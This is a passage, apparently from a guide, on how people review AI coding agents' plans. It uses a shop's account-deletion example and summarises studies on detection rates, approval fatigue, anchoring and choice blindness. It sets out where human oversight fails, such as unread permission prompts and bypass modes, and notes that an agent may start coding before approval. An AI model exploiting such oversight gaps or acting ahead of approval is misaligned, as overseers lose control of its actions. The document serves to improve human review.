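None of the tests so far catches the fourth fault, a false premise. The plan even passes Ben's example, because it does preserve his invoice. To find a false premise, the reviewer has to pick out the statements about how things are now, rather than what the agent will do, and check them against the system. These statements often follow a "because". The shop's draft has one, the claim about invoices in line 1.

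Some claims in a draft are unstated assumptions. Parnas and Weiss give the example of a function that reports which mode a device is in. Anyone who includes such a function in a design assumes that the software can detect the mode, and a reviewer may never think to question that. Similarly, line 8 of the shop's draft hides deactivated customers from the staff's search, which keeps them out of sight only if staff have no other way to look customers up. Parnas and Weiss had designers write such assumptions out, partly so that people who don't program could check them.

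The owner does not read code, but she can have this claim tested. She asks the agent to copy the database, create a customer with an invoice in the copy, delete the customer record and show her the result. Anthropic advises users to ask for evidence, such as the command the agent ran and its output, rather than just a statement that something works. Opening the copy and looking for the invoice herself is better still, if she can. She finds the invoice there, so the agent's reason for keeping customer records no longer holds.

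This step usually requires the most work. It can take half an hour and may need a developer, so it makes sense to start with the claims that would change the most lines if they were wrong. The decision to deactivate depends on the claim about invoices, and lines 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 10 depend on that decision. Claims can wait if an error in them would be obvious. If the shop has no account settings page, the agent will discover that when it tries to add the button.

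Wrong beliefs about the project played a part in 12% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' logs. The most common cause, in 41% of those episodes, was that the agent acted before it had gathered enough information. It therefore makes sense to check claims with no stated basis before claims the agent can support with a test.

If the owner had simply read the draft through, she would probably have noticed the restore screen, since it is a whole feature she never mentioned. She might have noticed the word "deactivated", or taken it for a programmer's way of saying "deleted". She would probably have accepted the claim about invoices, which sounds like the agent being careful, though a developer who knew the database might have caught it. Almost any reader would miss the fault involving the mailing service.

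### Reading the research before the plan

Tane (2026), a developer, checks an agent's understanding of the existing system before it plans any changes. *How I Use Claude Code* describes this routine, which he settled on after about nine months with Anthropic's agent. He first tells the agent to study the relevant part of the project in depth and write everything it learns to a file called research.md. He insists on a file rather than a chat summary so that he has something to review. He then reads the file and corrects the agent's misunderstandings. In his experience, the worst mistakes are changes that work in isolation but break the system around them, such as a function that ignores an existing cache.

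In the shop, the agent would have recorded its finding about customers and invoices in such a file before there was a design for the finding to support. HumanLayer's separate research step has the same purpose, although Tane gives the agent broader instructions.

Next he asks for a plan in a second file, plan.md, and opens it in his own editor. He types his objections into the text beside the parts they concern. Some are two words long, such as "not optional" beside a parameter the agent had made optional. In another he tells the agent to remove a section on caching because the project doesn't need it. In a longer one he explains that visibility belongs to a whole list, not to its individual items, since everything in a public list is public, and asks the agent to restructure that part of the plan. He then tells the agent to address all the notes in the file, adding "don't implement yet".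 Without those words, he says, the agent starts coding as soon as it thinks the plan is good enough.

He repeats this one to six times, has the agent add a detailed task list, and then lets it implement the whole plan without stopping. He prefers his own files to plan mode because he can annotate them and they stay in the project.

This is one person's account, with no comparison beyond his recollection of working without a plan. Tane also knows the code and decides what the product should do, so he can judge both substitutions and false premises in the same reading, while the shop owner can judge only the substitutions. Tane's published notes all respond to something already on the page, and none supplies a missing piece of work, although he says he also uses notes to add constraints. Because margin notes need existing text beside them, a reviewer who works this way should also read from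 the request to the draft and write whatever is missing at the end of the file.

### Step 6: approve, edit, object or start again

Approval is right when every example succeeds, every item on the list has a line, and the claims that matter have held up. Even then, some questions remain open. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed said that a plan cannot hold all of his intent, that the agent fills some of it in "by guessing", and that he sees those guesses only in the finished work. The owner should therefore keep the examples of Ana, Ben and Carla to check the finished work.

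It is best for the reviewer to edit the text herself when she knows the exact replacement and no other line depends on the one she is changing. If the restore screen had been the only fault, the owner could have deleted line 10 and the part of line 11 about testing it. But an edit can also leave the rest of the plan inconsistent with the changed line. If she had replaced "set the status to 'deactivated'" in line 6 with "delete the customer record", the draft would still have contained a status column, a login refusal for deactivated accounts and an instruction in line 1 to keep every record. The agent would then have had to decide which instructions to follow.

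Written objections are better when the reviewer knows what is wrong but not how to fix it, or when the correction affects several lines. The owner doesn't know how to remove an address from the mailing service, but she can write that Carla's address must be removed from it and let the agent work out the steps. In Claude Code she would choose "No, keep planning" and type this. xAI's coding agent lets the reviewer attach comments to selected lines, then either request changes or approve the plan with the comments still pending. Approving with pending comments suits small preferences, but the agent starts building before the reviewer has seen how it understood the comments, so a comment about what "delete" means should go back as a request for changes.

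Starting again is best when the agent has misunderstood the goal, because most of the draft then follows from that mistake. Anthropic advises starting a fresh session with a better prompt once the user has corrected the agent more than twice on the same issue, since by then the context is full of failed approaches. Park and colleagues quote a developer on Reddit who said that successive fixes led the agent to build on its own earlier assumptions. Tane refines a plan over six rounds in a single long session and says he has not seen performance decline as the context fills, but he does this only when he accepts the plan's direction. When work goes in the wrong direction, he reverts it and gives the agent a narrower request.

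A new session loses what the agent learned about the project, unless it wrote its findings to a file. It also costs the owner another review. For the shop's draft that is a fair price, since seven of the twelve lines depend on deactivation. The corrected request might read:

> Let customers delete their accounts. Afterwards we must keep only the personal data about them that the law requires. We have to keep invoices, and I have checked that deleting a customer record does not delete them. Our mailing service has its own copy of names and email addresses, so remove customers there too. Don't build a way to restore deleted accounts.

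The owner adds the three examples underneath. The agent will read them this time, so its next draft will probably mention Ana, Ben and Carla, and may say that each case works. She should still ask which line of the draft removes Ana's address, and whether the agent has checked that the mailing service lets the shop delete a subscriber.

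## How often reviewers catch a wrong plan

The shop owner could find every fault in her draft by following the six steps. Measuring how often real reviewers find such faults is harder, because ordinary use of an approval step doesn't reveal which plans were wrong. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans they see, but nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were wrong, or how many of the approved ones.

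Researchers therefore show reviewers both sound drafts and drafts with known faults, and count the objections to each. The detection rate is the share of faulty drafts that reviewers recognise as faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that they object to. Researchers need both rates, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every faulty draft. If reviewers object to 40% of the faulty drafts and 40% of the sound ones, their objections don't help identify which drafts are faulty.

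### Everyday tasks with an agent's plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, recruited 248 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person worked through six tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The tasks were exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent had a numbered plan for each task, which it carried out in a simulation. Three of the six plans contained a fault.

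About half the participants (121 people) could edit the plans before the agent started, and the other 127 could not. In each group, some people also supervised the agent's actions one at a time, while the rest let it run. For each task, everyone answered a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct result.

In the currency task, the request was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan's first main step was to log in, and its second covered both transactions, as steps 2.1 and 2.2. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. The tutorial at the start explained the format, and a participant who remembered it could press a button to split the step in two. In other tasks, the credit-card plan was missing a step to look up the full card number,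 and the repair plan ended with an unnecessary step to notify the user.

Among the people who could not edit, between 3% and 21% distrusted a faulty plan, depending on the task and the group, and between 3% and 19% distrusted a sound one. Both figures averaged about 13% across the tasks, so these participants were no more suspicious of faulty plans than of sound ones.

That comparison is a little unfair to participants, because they were asked about the result. The credit-card plan was faulty, but the agent completed the task correctly in 78% of runs in one of these groups and 72% in the other. Someone who trusted that plan was usually right about the outcome, yet He and colleagues counted the answer as misplaced trust. The currency task is a cleaner test. In the two groups that could not edit, the agent never completed both transactions, and only 11% of participants in one group and 20%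 in the other had said they did not trust the plan.

Editing helped a little where the plan was wrong, raising the share of currency tasks that ended correctly from zero to 10% in one group and 13% in the other. But participants also edited the three sound plans, whose average quality dropped from 5.0 on a five-point scale to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing did the most harm on the alarm task. Without supervision of the agent's actions, the success rate was 95% when participants could not edit the plan and 75% when they could. With supervision, it was 89% and 82%. Averaged over all six tasks, plan quality was slightly lower in the groups that could edit.

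Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps about twice as often as they added them (394 times versus 183) and split steps 126 times. These counts don't measure whether the edits improved the plans.

Working on a plan did not make people better at judging it, as the researchers had expected it would. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan in 50% or 51% of cases. Three of the six plans were sound and three were faulty, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would score 50%. People who could edit were less confident about the planning stage than people who could not, and they reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, but they were no better at telling which plans were faulty. One participant who found the planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

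The shop owner has better reasons to read carefully than these participants had. They earned about £8 an hour, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and the television repair they booked was fictional. All three faulty plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a fault from the effect of the task. The biggest difference is that no plan in the experiment pursued the wrong goal. To spot the fault in the currency plan, a participant needed to know how the agent turned steps into actions, and knowing what the user wanted would not have helped.

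### Specifications one line long

An assertion is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a condition is false. Programmers can use one to state what must be true of the result of a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program). The assertion then works as a very short specification, which a reviewer can compare with a description of the function's purpose.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, ten assertions each. Older OpenAI models had written the assertions, which included one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions. The programmers saw each assertion alongside the function and a plain-English description of the function's purpose. They were asked to assume that the function was right and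 decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

One of the functions takes two lists of numbers and returns the numbers that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. The correct assertion checks that every returned number occurs in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no duplicates. The incorrect assertion goes through the first list, keeps each number that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the function's result, sorts the kept numbers, and checks that they equal the result.

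If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1. The incorrect assertion goes through the first list and keeps both 1s, because 1 is in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. It then compares 1, 1 with the function's single 1 and reports an error. The "exactly once" condition, which seems to guard against duplicates, doesn't remove the second 1 because it counts occurrences in the function's result.

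Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion for this function, 92% accepted it, while 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect assertion passes both worked examples in the function's description because neither has a repeated number in the first list. To find the error by testing, a programmer would have needed to invent a third example.

Across all the functions, participants recognised 49.0% of the incorrect assertions as incorrect and 73.9% of the correct ones as correct (a false-alarm rate of 26%). Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not they had judged it correctly. The researchers found no sign that programming experience, Python skill or practice with assertions improved accuracy. People who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with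 97 seconds for people who missed one.

The figures for single functions vary a great deal, and each rests on only about fourteen people. For one function, 82% caught the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one, so most reviewers objected to whatever they saw. For another, 75% caught the incorrect assertion, which left out a requirement that the inputs be whole numbers, and 82% accepted the correct one. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked, and some of them found this gap by comparing the assertion with the description item by item. That is encouraging for reviewers who check the draft against each item in the request, provided the request includes the missing item. The shop owner's request doesn't mention the mailing service, so this kind of check wouldn't reveal a gap there.

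Some participants also saw a comment explaining the assertion in plain English. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that such comments would help, but they found no overall benefit, even from comments that described the assertion exactly. Participants shown comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions judged 54% of assertions correctly, against 63% for those with no comment, though the researchers mention this gap only as an observation. Their accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments, and their confidence was significantly higher than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). An agent's short summary of a long plan has the same weakness if it leaves out a condition, because it may make the owner more confident in the plan without making them better informed about it.

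The study counted an assertion as correct if it never rejected a right answer, so a correct assertion can still be a poor specification. The correct assertion in the list example would accept a function that always returned an empty list, because an empty list contains no wrong numbers. Participants rated how completely each assertion described its function, but their ratings agreed only weakly with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion would catch. The 49% therefore applies only to false assertions, and the study gives no detection rate for requirements that an assertion failed to cover.

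Half the assertions in the study were wrong. An agent in daily use should make fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of the objections to its work would be justified. Suppose an agent gets ten specifications in a hundred wrong, and its reviewers perform like these programmers. They will catch about five of the ten and object to about 23 of the 90 good ones. Fewer than one objection in five will then be justified, and about 7% of the approved specifications will still be wrong, against 10% with no review at all. The objections do help to tell wrong specifications from right ones, unlike those in the study of everyday tasks. A false alarm does little harm if the reviewer asks a question and the agent answers it. It does more if the reviewer rewrites a sound plan, as some people did with the alarms.

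This experiment tests misreadings more directly than the first, because each participant compared a stated purpose with a model's version of it. But someone else had stated the purpose, and the functions were tiny. The researchers had set out to study comments and noticed the gap between 74% and 49% only later. They treat that part of the analysis as exploratory, although the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

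### Pilots and a computer's proposal

Aviation researchers studied how people review a computer's plans decades before today's language models. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to change the route of a flight that had run into bad weather. The pilots were split into three groups of ten, and all of them used a computer with weather maps. Pilots in the first group drew their own routes, and the computer only calculated the fuel, times and altitudes. Those in the second group could also set limits, such as "no turbulence", and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. In the third group, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, and the pilots could accept it, keep the original route or make their own.

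All the pilots worked on the same four flights. The third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed so that the computer would suggest a poor route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, and with its usual settings it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, although a western route was better. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and the two could have merged, so the plan in effect rested on a false premise that it didn't state.

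| Group | Pilots who chose the eastern route |
| :-- | :-- |
| Drew their own routes | 1 of 10 |
| Could ask the computer for a route | 3 of 10 |
| Saw the computer's route at once | 4 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes the same experiment and says that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. That is accurate, but the counts were four pilots and one. With groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 30% of the time.

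Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's route at once still worked out at least one other kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them drew the western route, rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end of it, and went back to the computer's suggestion. They did not hold the computer's route to the same standard. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

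Good suggestions did help the pilots, however. Reviewers who make the first plan themselves avoid the computer's mistakes but make more of their own. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south around a storm, where headwinds added about 3% to their fuel use and eight minutes to the flight. Only one of the 20 pilots who had the computer's suggestions went south. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot working without suggestions drew a detour that burned 24% more fuel than the sensible western route.

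On the first flight, the computer's route was acceptable, though it passed close to a storm. Nine of the ten pilots who were shown it right away chose it, as did nine of the ten who could ask for a route. Only two of the ten who had to draw their own chose it, and six chose a route farther from the storm. They had drawn their routes one leg at a time, which led them to a close-up map that clearly showed how near the storm was. Layton and colleagues admit that they missed this when they designed the exercise, and that they behaved much like the pilots who got the computer's suggestion.

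*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) describes a later experiment that came even closer to an approval step. An aircraft's automated systems proposed actions, and the pilot had to consent to them. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction asked for two things that could not both happen, or the automation proposed an inappropriate way to carry out an acceptable instruction.

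The professional pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially when they were short of time, and so did not stop the proposed action. They did worst when the automation had handled a good instruction badly, which is like an agent drafting a plan that departs from a sound request. Because every descent contained a conflict, the experiment could not measure how often pilots raise false alarms about sound proposals.

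### The four studies side by side

The shop owner is reviewing a draft of something she wants herself. The table shows whether the people in these experiments were also reviewing something they wanted themselves, because that affects how far the results apply to her.

| Study | Reviewers and drafts | Caught when faulty | Objected to when sound | Was the reviewer the person whose intent was at stake? |
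| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| He and colleagues | 127 people who could not edit an agent's plans for everyday tasks | 3–21% distrusted the plan | 3–19% distrusted the plan | No. The researchers wrote the tasks. |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers judging one-line specifications | 49% | 26% | No. Somebody else had described what each function was for. |
| Layton and colleagues | 10 airline pilots who saw a computer's route at once | 6 of 10 chose another route | 1 of 10 on the first flight | Partly. Pilots used their own judgement of a good route, on an imaginary flight. |
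| Olson and Sarter | 30 airline pilots consenting to automated actions | Pilots often missed the conflict | No sound proposals in the study | Mostly no. The instructions came from air traffic control. |

The percentages in the third column measure different things. A participant who distrusts a plan may not know what is wrong with it, and a pilot who takes another route may simply prefer it. The programmers judged whether a particular statement was true, which is closer to catching a fault, but with only two possible answers, some will have guessed correctly. None of the first three studies required reviewers to say what the fault was, so the share who could have told the agent what to fix is probably lower than these figures.

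An average of the four would be meaningless, but the table gives reason to doubt that an approval step catches nearly all faulty drafts. Even professionals judging short items in their own field missed about half of the faulty ones. The programmers were judging old models' work. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but it is not obvious that the remaining mistakes are any easier to see.

No study in the table settles whether people are better at catching a wrong plan when the intent is their own. The owner knows things that no written task would include, such as the customer who complained about the newsletter, so a draft that ignores them may strike her as wrong before she can say why. But she also knows what she meant by "delete", so she may read that meaning into a sentence that says "deactivated". A stranger working from a written description doesn't have that expectation and might notice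 the mismatch.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers planted misreadings in an agent's plan and counted how many of them human reviewers caught. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes a related study of finished work. The researchers planted 36 errors in a research paper written by an agent and gave machine-learning researchers at most an hour to review it as they would for a conference. Some reviewers had only the paper and its code, while others could also question an audit agent, a second system meant to help find errors. Reviewers briefly summarized, located and explained each problem, and the experimenters compared these notes with the list of planted errors. This method is a better model for testing plan review than a question about trust, because a vague feeling that something is off would not count for much.

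Misreadings are harder to plant than errors in a paper, because the experimenter has to know what the person wants in order to get it wrong deliberately. In the four studies above, the experimenters mostly avoided this problem by supplying the purpose themselves, which also told the reviewers exactly what to check against.

A workable study might start by interviewing people who run small online shops and already use agents. Before any agent is involved, the researchers would ask each person to describe a change they want and give some examples of how it should work. The participant would then type a request to the agent as usual, and the researchers would compare it with the interview to see what it leaves out.

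The experimenters use both texts to prepare a sound draft and four faulty ones, each with a single misreading. For the account-deletion feature, the misreadings could be the deactivation, the forgotten mailing service, the restore screen and the wrong claim about invoices. For the draft with the wrong claim, the experimenters have to know how the database behaves, and participants need some way to find out.

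Each participant would see only one of the five versions for a given request, because anyone who has seen the restore screen once will look for it again. They would approve, edit or reject the draft in the tool they normally use. They would explain any objections, and the researchers would count a fault as caught only if an objection identified it. Rejecting the deactivation draft because of the button's colour, for example, would not count. The researchers would stop the agent before it acted on a planted fault.

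Afterwards the researcher and the participant would go through the draft together, line by line, to check whether a supposedly sound draft really was sound. Otherwise, the researchers might record a false alarm when the participant had noticed a real misreading that the researchers had missed. They would also identify participants who changed their minds about what they wanted while reading, which is a legitimate result of a review but doesn't show that the participant detected an error.

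A second group would review the same drafts with only the request to go on, as a colleague or an outside developer might, to test whether owning the intent matters. The study's most useful result would be the difference between the groups for each kind of misreading. The owners might well catch the misreading about the mailing service more often and the misreading of "deactivated" less often.

Such a study would be large. To have a four-in-five chance of telling a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%, by the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 93 reviews of faulty drafts in each group. Testing four kinds of misreading with two groups of reviewers would therefore take 744 reviews. If only one draft in five is faulty, so that participants don't expect a fault every time, the total is over 3,700. The expense may be one reason nobody seems to have done it. A smaller version could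 test only substitutions and omissions and make half the drafts faulty. It would need about 750 reviews in total, but its participants would probably be more alert than the shop owner is on an ordinary working day.

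## Why reviewers approve plans they have not checked

Suppose the shop owner approves the draft with all four faults still in it. She may have pressed "Yes" after a glance at the first two lines, or she may have read all twelve and found them sensible. The session's log and the resulting shop look the same either way, but the remedies differ. A reviewer who didn't read the draft needs fewer drafts, shorter ones or more time, but one who read it all and noticed nothing will probably miss the faults on a second reading too, because the draft gave her no reason to object.

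One question will usually distinguish a reviewer who read the draft from one who skipped it, provided the answer is in the draft and not in the request. For the shop, it could be "What can support staff do after a customer has deleted an account?" A reviewer who read the draft will answer that staff can restore the account, and may notice the problem while saying so, but one who skipped it will have to guess.

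### Approving without reading

Most of the evidence on unread approvals concerns permission prompts, where an agent stops to ask whether it may run a command or open a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. The developers rated how often they approved seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, without close review. Of these developers, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and other outside services.

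About half of the respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. But developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what an agent changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

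Developers who gave their agents more freedom also approved more of their actions without review. Wu and colleagues compared the freedom that people allowed in eleven activities, such as testing and documentation, with their approval habits for the seven types of action. They found links in 48 of the 77 pairings, most of them weak to moderate. Freedom in planning was linked to unreviewed approval of all seven types. The researchers found no sign that people who delegate more make up for it with closer review or extra safeguards.

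Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavier users probably hear of more incidents, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents.

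The survey relies on people's own accounts of the previous month and can't show cause and effect. Wu and colleagues also point out that a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar or harmless, so they treat it as a habit rather than an error.

Anthropic finds that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. The company calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" many times stop paying attention to what they approve. Many users also set Claude Code to skip prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, half of the active users of its command-line program had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

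Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. The technology news site The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

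Both readings fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still went uninterrupted. But watching an agent carry out an approved plan is a weak substitute for reading the plan. If the agent faithfully builds the wrong thing, an observer sees little to react to. If the shop owner watched the agent add the status column, she would see it competently doing what she had agreed to.

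Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. The drop suggests that people had stopped reading the prompts, since they were unlikely to become worse at recognising a dangerous command during a session. Some of the early misses may have come from testers who read the command and didn't see the danger. The testers were not risking projects of their own. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and reported that its classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

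### How far this carries over to plans

These percentages don't apply directly to plans. A person may get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a working day, mostly for harmless commands, and soon learns that "yes" is nearly always the right answer. A plan arrives only once per task and is visibly important. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, thirteen times the rate for single actions. If they approved plans as habitually as single actions, they would rarely reject one.

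The average rejection rate may not show whether users check plans, however. If one user rejects every first plan with "make it shorter" and another approves everything on sight, their combined rejection rate looks reasonable, but neither has checked a plan against what they wanted. No one seems to have published figures on how plan approvals change over a long session or a year of use.

The conditions that wear people down can also arise when they review plans. Kiro's usual workflow requires two decisions on every feature, and HumanLayer's automated process soon left a queue of unread research files. A developer running four agents may see as many plans in a morning as a cautious user sees in a week. Approving plans then probably starts to resemble approving permission prompts, although the evidence is only by analogy.

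The finding about careful code reviewers probably carries over better, because it concerns the person and not the number of prompts. Someone can be strict about one kind of check and lax about another. A developer may reason that a plan is only provisional and that she will catch any mistake when she reads the code. Reading the code can catch a bug, but it will catch a misreading of her request only if she still compares the code with what she originally wanted, and by then the agent has built it. The shop owner can't rely on this reasoning because she has no later check.

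A team can easily check whether its members read plans at all by recording, automatically or by hand, when each plan appeared, how long it was and when the reviewer answered. A reviewer who approves a 300-line plan in 40 seconds has not read it in full. A long response time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the plan, since they may have been doing something else.

### Reading without noticing

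Reviewers who do read a draft start from what it proposes and tend to adjust it, usually too little, instead of working out their own answer. Psychologists call this anchoring. An anchored reviewer can look diligent. In the one-page version of the shop's draft, the agent asks whether staff should be able to restore an account indefinitely or only for a set period. The owner thinks about it and answers "thirty days". She has improved the draft, but she has also accepted a restore screen that she never wanted.

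There is little direct evidence of anchoring on agents' plans, and the flight exercise by Layton and colleagues was too small to settle the matter. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) offers an explanation of how a reader can miss a decision altogether. People may not recognise a choice when the text presents it as inevitable or as fact. The paper draws on Variation Theory, according to which a person who never encounters an alternative may not see that there was anything to decide. "Add a status column to the customer table", for example, reads as the standard way to do the job, and the plan never mentions the alternative of deleting the record.

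Anchoring explains why a reviewer might prefer the agent's proposal to her own. Psychologists have also found people who defend the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). One was that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers had designed the sheet so that when participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper came away and left reworded statements beside their original ratings. In the email statement, "forbidden" had become "permitted". The researchers then asked participants to read some answers aloud and explain them.

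Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers, most of them on the spot, though this count includes people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. They accepted the other 53%, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the position they had just rejected. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale, participants accepted nearly a third of the reversals. Hall and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

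Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the same idea with text written by AI models. Fifty people read pairs of answers and picked the better one in each pair. Four times per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked for their reasons. They objected to 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that mentioned the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

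The analogy with plan approval is loose. Nobody tells the shop owner that the agent's draft is her own earlier statement, and she can scroll up to reread her request. She also cares about her customers, while Wu's participants had no stake in the answers they compared. But caring may help less than one would hope. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no such advantage for choices that mattered to the chooser personally. People may also notice the swap and be too polite to mention it, but that study tested whether a tendency to go along with social demands explains the effect, and its data did not support the idea. A draft can also mislead without reversing anything. "Deactivated" is much closer in meaning to "deleted" than "permitted" is to "forbidden", so the change may be harder to notice.

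The experiments undermine one common safeguard, asking reviewers why they approved. In Wu's study, the reasons people gave for choices they had never made were no shorter than their reasons for real choices and took no less time to write. A manager who asks the shop owner why she agreed to deactivation may well hear that customers often change their minds. The owner's notes on Ana, Ben and Carla are harder to reinterpret because she wrote them before she saw the draft.

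Reviewers may also miss faults because they did not do the work themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java programming tasks. Each person solved one task alone and one with an AI chat assistant. For the third, they read only the description, and somebody else had prepared the solution. Participants then looked for small faults that the experimenter had inserted into each solution, such as a calculation off by one or a reversed condition.

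| Code | Faults found | Share of marked places that were not faults |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| The participant wrote it | 88.5% | 2.4% |
| The participant produced it with the assistant | 80% | 3.4% |
| The participant had never seen it | 66.9% | 12.7% |

Participants also took much longer to find each fault in code they had not written. They reported recognising from memory 59% of the faults they found in their own code, against 34% of those they found in the assisted code. Those who copied much of the task description into the chat and kept most of the output were the slowest to find faults in the resulting code.

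Someone who types a sentence and receives a finished plan is closest to the third row, because she knows the task but took no part in the solution. Someone who worked the plan out with the agent, question by question, is probably nearer the second. But the experiment makes reviewers look better at finding faults than they usually are. The participants knew there were faults, were looking for them, and had a correct description of the task. The programs were tiny, and the sample was small. Reviewers ordinarily get no such warning, and a fault in a plan can be an omission.

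### What an approval rate says about reviewers

It would be unfair to call reviewers careless only because they approve most plans. A team that approves 95% of its agents' plans may be rubber-stamping them, or it may have a good agent and people who write clear requests. Anthropic thinks that most permission prompts are for safe, routine commands. Approving a safe command or a sound plan is the right decision, whether or not the reviewer read it.

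A 95% approval rate can occur in very different situations. Suppose two teams each review 100 plans and, for simplicity, that neither rejects a sound one.

| | Team A | Team B |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Wrong plans among the 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong plans rejected | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong plans approved | 0 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Share of approved plans that are wrong | 0% | 16% |

Team A catches every flaw in the plans it reviews, and Team B catches a quarter of them. The two teams look the same from the outside, and Team B can't tell that it is missing flaws until the finished work comes back.

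The rejection rate *r* depends on the share of plans that are wrong (*b*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*).

*r* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

The approval log supplies only *r*, which leaves one equation with three unknowns, so more logging cannot establish whether the reviewers are good. A low approval rate, such as the one for plans in Claude Code, cannot establish this either.

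### Planting errors

The solution is to measure *d* separately. A colleague puts one error into each of several of the team's drafts and notes where it is. The reviewers handle these drafts along with all the others, and the colleague counts how many of the errors they find.

Suppose the reviewers find 8 of 20, or 40%. With so few drafts, luck has a large effect, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 19% to 64%. If the true detection rate were 19%, reviewers would find eight or more in only about one in forty such tests, and if it were 64%, they would find eight or fewer about as rarely. Even so, the result rules out Team A, which would have found all 20. The reviewers could still be Team B, which would have found five on average and eight or more about one time in ten.

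The team can now use its log to estimate how many of its plans are wrong. If it rejects 5% of its plans, never objects to a sound one and catches 40% of the wrong ones, then 12.5% of its plans are wrong, and about 8% of the plans it approves are wrong. Across the interval for the detection rate, the estimate of wrong plans ranges from roughly 8% to 26%. If the reviewers also object to 2% of sound plans, the 12.5% estimate falls to about 8%. Planting more errors would narrow the range. If reviewers caught 40 of 100, the interval for the detection rate would be about 30% to 50%.

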